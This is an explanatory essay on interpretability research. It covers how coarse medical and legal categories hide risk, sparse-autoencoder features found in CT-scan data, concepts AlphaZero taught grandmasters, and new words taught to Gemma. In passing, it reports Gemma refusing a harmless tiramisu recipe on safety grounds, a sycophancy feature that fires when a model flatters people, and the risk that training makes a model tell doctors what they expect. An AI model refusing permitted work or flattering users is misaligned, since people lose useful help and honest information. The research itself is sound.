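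The site codes preserve only 19% of the variation. The average death rate is 12.6% for urinary infections and 26.4% for lung infections. In state 4, 50 patients have a urinary infection, and their real risk of death is 40%. A doctor who knew nothing about one of these patients would estimate the risk at the overall average of 19.5%. After learning, correctly, that the patient has a urinary infection, the doctor would lower the estimate to 12.6%. The correct site code moves the doctor's estimate in the wrong direction for 300 of the 1,000 patients.

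The model's four states don't determine the site either. A model that tracked only these states would have to predict "urinary" for states 1 and 2 and "lung" for states 3 and 4, and it would be right for 70% of patients.

Nesting doesn't guarantee a useful answer. If a code book put states 1 and 4 in one category and states 2 and 3 in the other, the categories' average death rates would be 21% and 18%. Even if the model always gave the correct code, the code would convey almost nothing about risk.

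### Having a concept and making a claim

Finding a direction for sepsis in a model's activations doesn't show that the model represents a particular patient as having sepsis. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the concepts a system uses, such as "sepsis", from the propositions it represents, such as "this patient has sepsis", which can be true or false. In his example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

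Clinical notes often mention a disease without saying that the patient has it. A direction for sepsis might be active on "blood cultures negative, sepsis ruled out", on "her brother died of sepsis" and on "if this is sepsis, start antibiotics within the hour". To show that the model represents the patient as septic, researchers would have to show that it links sepsis to the patient and treats this as a fact, not a possibility. Chalmers calls belief, supposition and desire different attitudes to a proposition. He allows for looser versions of these attitudes that even a thermostat could have, so the distinction doesn't depend on whether a model has a mind.

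Probes can partly recover propositions. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds names in a text, another finds countries, and a third matches the names to the countries. Together they produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". A medical version might identify which of two patients in a note has sepsis. Training it would require texts for which researchers know who has sepsis, which is easy with invented patients and much harder with real ones.

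SAE features are further from propositions. A few may correspond to whole propositions, but there are far too many propositions for each to have a feature. Some features may not represent concepts either. Chalmers points out that a sycophancy feature is active when the model flatters someone, and a model could flatter people without representing the concept of flattery. Neither probes nor SAEs readily distinguish a belief from a goal or a probability. Chalmers also allows that our language may be unable to express some propositions, which might then need new notation. "This patient is in state 4" may be such a proposition.

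### Giving the coarse answer and stating the loss

The simplest solution is to keep the human category and add how far the patient departs from it: "The infection is urinary, but the estimated risk of death is 40%, about three times the average for that code." A doctor can use this without learning a new concept, and the hospital can check it by counting deaths among the 50 patients in state 4 with urinary infections. About 20 would die if the model's estimate is right, and about 6 if their risk is average for the code.

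This only helps with differences that someone thought to ask about. If two states had the same death rate but only one responded to steroids, an estimate of the risk of death would not distinguish them. Training could also teach a model to state the loss that a doctor would expect, which would make it a human simulator again. Checking against deaths gives some protection, because a death within a month is much less open to interpretation than a doctor's agreement with the model.

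### Searching for categories nobody asked for

A stated loss shows that the code leaves something out, but not what it leaves out. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are most useful for this kind of question, though they often do badly when people already know which concept they want. They review one evaluation in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better on 113 classification tasks than classifiers trained on the original activations. In another, four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, were better than the SAE at detecting 500 concepts. These results aren't surprising, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation. But unlike a probe, an SAE can suggest categories that nobody has named.

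Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a weak sense, for any concept that a researcher couldn't have named in advance as the answer. Someone might know what surprise is, for instance, without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines. Finding a familiar category in an unexpected place is useful, but it's different from finding a category that people have no word for.

*Glyph* may have done both. It studied 14,652 patients who had abdominal CT scans at Stanford's main hospital. Three models turned the scans, the radiologists' reports and recent laboratory results into separate embeddings, and SAEs found 4,285 features in them. *Glyph* then tested every feature against 141 diagnoses that patients first received between one and four years after the scan. Of the 604,185 feature-diagnosis pairs, 4,463 passed a very strict significance test, and 397 features were in at least one of those pairs.

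They repeated the tests on 26,976 other patients without retraining anything. At the same hospital, 69% of the associations reappeared, and at a community hospital, 74% did. At the Mayo Clinic, too few patients had laboratory results to test features based on them, but 55% of the associations from scans and reports reappeared. Only 1,198 associations (27%) remained after adjustment for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, drinking and up to ten other features. The feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations, as might be expected of a sign that many illnesses can produce.

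The most interesting feature is I87, which comes from the scans. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, across all 11 disease groups, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment. I87 tends to be active in people without a gallbladder, but that didn't explain its link to later illness. When the researchers covered parts of 15 scans to see what the feature responded to, covering areas around the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine had the most effect. The researchers call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", and nobody yet knows what it represents.

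I87 could be a real category that cuts across the ICD, like state 4 in the example, or several findings that the SAE merged. Replication at other hospitals doesn't show which, because the researchers used the same SAE each time and features can differ between training runs.

Other limitations also call for caution. *Glyph* derives its outcomes from ICD codes, and the image model was trained partly on diagnosis codes, so some features may predict both coding practices and disease. The analysis also treats repeated scans of one patient as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The language model contributed the least. The 3,315 features from its report embeddings produced only 858 associations, while 343 image features produced 2,251.

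The researchers predicted 21 diagnoses using markers they found in published studies, then added ten features for each diagnosis. The added features modestly improved predictions for new patients, raising the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774. For sepsis it rose from 0.673 to 0.706, but for dementia it didn't improve.

### Teaching people the model's category

If a feature like I87 turns out to be a real category, doctors could try to learn it. The best evidence that experts can learn a machine's categories comes from chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

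They started with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. In each, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a sparse direction $v$ that scored the chosen line higher at every step:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and the worse line. The inequality is reversed for ideas that consist in avoiding something.

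Most of these directions were no use for teaching. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each direction, and kept the direction only if this student got better at new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the directions. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's own games didn't account for them better than human games did.

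Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Judging by the percentages, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's ideas and 24 of 52 afterwards. This is encouraging, but the study didn't include a comparison with puzzles based on ideas they hadn't studied. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned that AlphaZero tends to choose odd-looking moves. They didn't seem to learn one idea at all, which was to give up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one. Some mentioned the right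 move in their comments but chose another, perhaps out of habit.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the ideas. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models will need new words. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might capture any concept. But it would be impractical to describe a house from scratch at every mention, and hard to form words like "houseboat" from such descriptions. A familiar label can also mislead. Researchers who call a unit in a network the "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

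In one experiment, the researchers taught the language model Gemma a new word for answers that it rated highly. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings, so its response to the new word revealed something about how it rated answers. The effect on the ratings was small, though, with answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "extremely not".

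A larger experiment gives some idea of how much existing words lose. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma-3-4B new words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, wrong or very short ones. They trained only the new word's embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged. Then they asked the model what the word meant and put its explanation in the prompt in place of the word. They measured how far each version moved the answers from Gemma's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

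| What the prompt contained | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description | 83% |
| The best single synonym | 39% |
| The first synonym | 25% |

A second model compiled the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. On average, the descriptions did almost as well as the new words, which supports the view that ordinary language is enough if people will tolerate the length. But for answers that overuse the word "like", the new word closed the whole gap, while the description closed only 32% of it. The researchers also chose categories that people already understand and taught the words to a model, so the study does not show whether doctors could learn a word for I87. An experiment like the one in chess could test this by using new scans instead of puzzles and comparing the doctors with a group who studied unrelated scans.

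### When the label hides the mismatch

A serious objection to searching for new categories this way is that researchers usually have a language model describe what each feature means, and it does so in existing human vocabulary. A feature that cuts across human categories may then get the name of whichever one it overlaps most.

*Glyph* shows how this could happen. Its labelling model compares data from 20 patients in whom a feature is highly active with data from 20 in whom it is inactive or nearly inactive, then writes a one-sentence description of the feature. The researchers then give the model this description and 40 new patients in random order. The description passes if the model sorts at least 75% of them correctly.

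Suppose an SAE had a feature that was active in state 4 of the example and inactive in state 1. In a typical sample, 16 of the 20 patients in state 4 would have lung infections, compared with 4 of the 20 in state 1. The label "lung infection" would sort 32 of the 40 patients correctly, or 80%, and pass. But its errors would include the patients in state 4 with urinary infections, for whom the site code was so misleading. Researchers would see the mismatch they were looking for only as part of the label's 20% error.

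For images, the labelling model is given only the radiologists' reports, so it can describe only what radiologists write down. Its labels passed for 52.5% of the image features, compared with 88.6% of the report features. Peng and colleagues' framework has a similar limit by definition, since it treats a concept as something that a natural-language description can pick out.

This is a reason to distrust the labels, but a much weaker reason to distrust the features. A failed label can be a useful clue. One image feature, I76, had no label that passed, but it predicted sepsis and bacterial pneumonia. When radiologists looked at the scans, they saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the reports didn't consistently mention. People already had words for this finding, but the labelling model had no access to the scans.

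Researchers can also hold the label fixed and check whether the feature still predicts what happens to patients. In the example, 40% of patients in state 4 with lung infections die, compared with about 17% of other patients with lung infections. If the feature meant only "lung infection", the two rates would be the same. *Glyph* ran a similar check on I87, whose link to later heart attacks persisted in several groups of patients with the same liver and surgical findings.

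Putting a label into a prompt, as Hewitt and colleagues did, tests how the label affects the model. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for one-sentence answers, the list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". A label can therefore have the right effect on a model and still mislead people, so it also needs to be tested with human readers.

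Checking a feature against outcomes works best when the outcomes don't depend on the categories in dispute. A feature that predicts future ICD codes might reflect doctors' tendency to order more tests for certain patients and so find more diseases. Deaths, or laboratory results from tests that every patient gets on a fixed schedule, would be better evidence.

### What could play the part of outcomes in law

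For questions of fact in law, the closest equivalent to a death rate is evidence that emerges after the ruling. If a model's activations suggest that a defendant knew a formula was secret and the court found otherwise, emails that surface years later could show which was right. Such cases are rare and probably unrepresentative, since someone needs a reason to keep looking.

An obvious test of a legal distinction is whether it predicts how courts decide later cases. Suppose a feature separates defendants who were certain that information was secret from those who only suspected it, and plaintiffs win 70% of the cases in one group and 40% in the other. Lawyers would have learned something about how courts behave. But a feature might predict decisions just as well because it tracks the defendant's wealth or race. Accurate prediction would then be evidence of bias, and there would be good reason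 not to adopt the category in law. Reversals on appeal are a somewhat better check, because they show where a higher court found a legal error. But losing parties choose which cases to appeal, and the higher court may share the bias.

A blind test with lawyers seems more promising. Researchers could collect pairs of cases that CATO treats alike, including some that the model separates and some that it doesn't. Lawyers who didn't know which pairs the model separated would say whether the decision in one case should settle the other, and why. If they tended to distinguish the same pairs as the model, for reasons that fit the purpose of the rule, this would support the new category.

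This test depends on human vocabulary, so the labelling objection applies to it too. That is less of a defect in law than in medicine, because a judge who has to give reasons couldn't rule against a defendant on the grounds that an unnamed feature was active. A doctor could order extra tests for patients who have I87 before anyone could explain what it was, if it predicted illness reliably enough.
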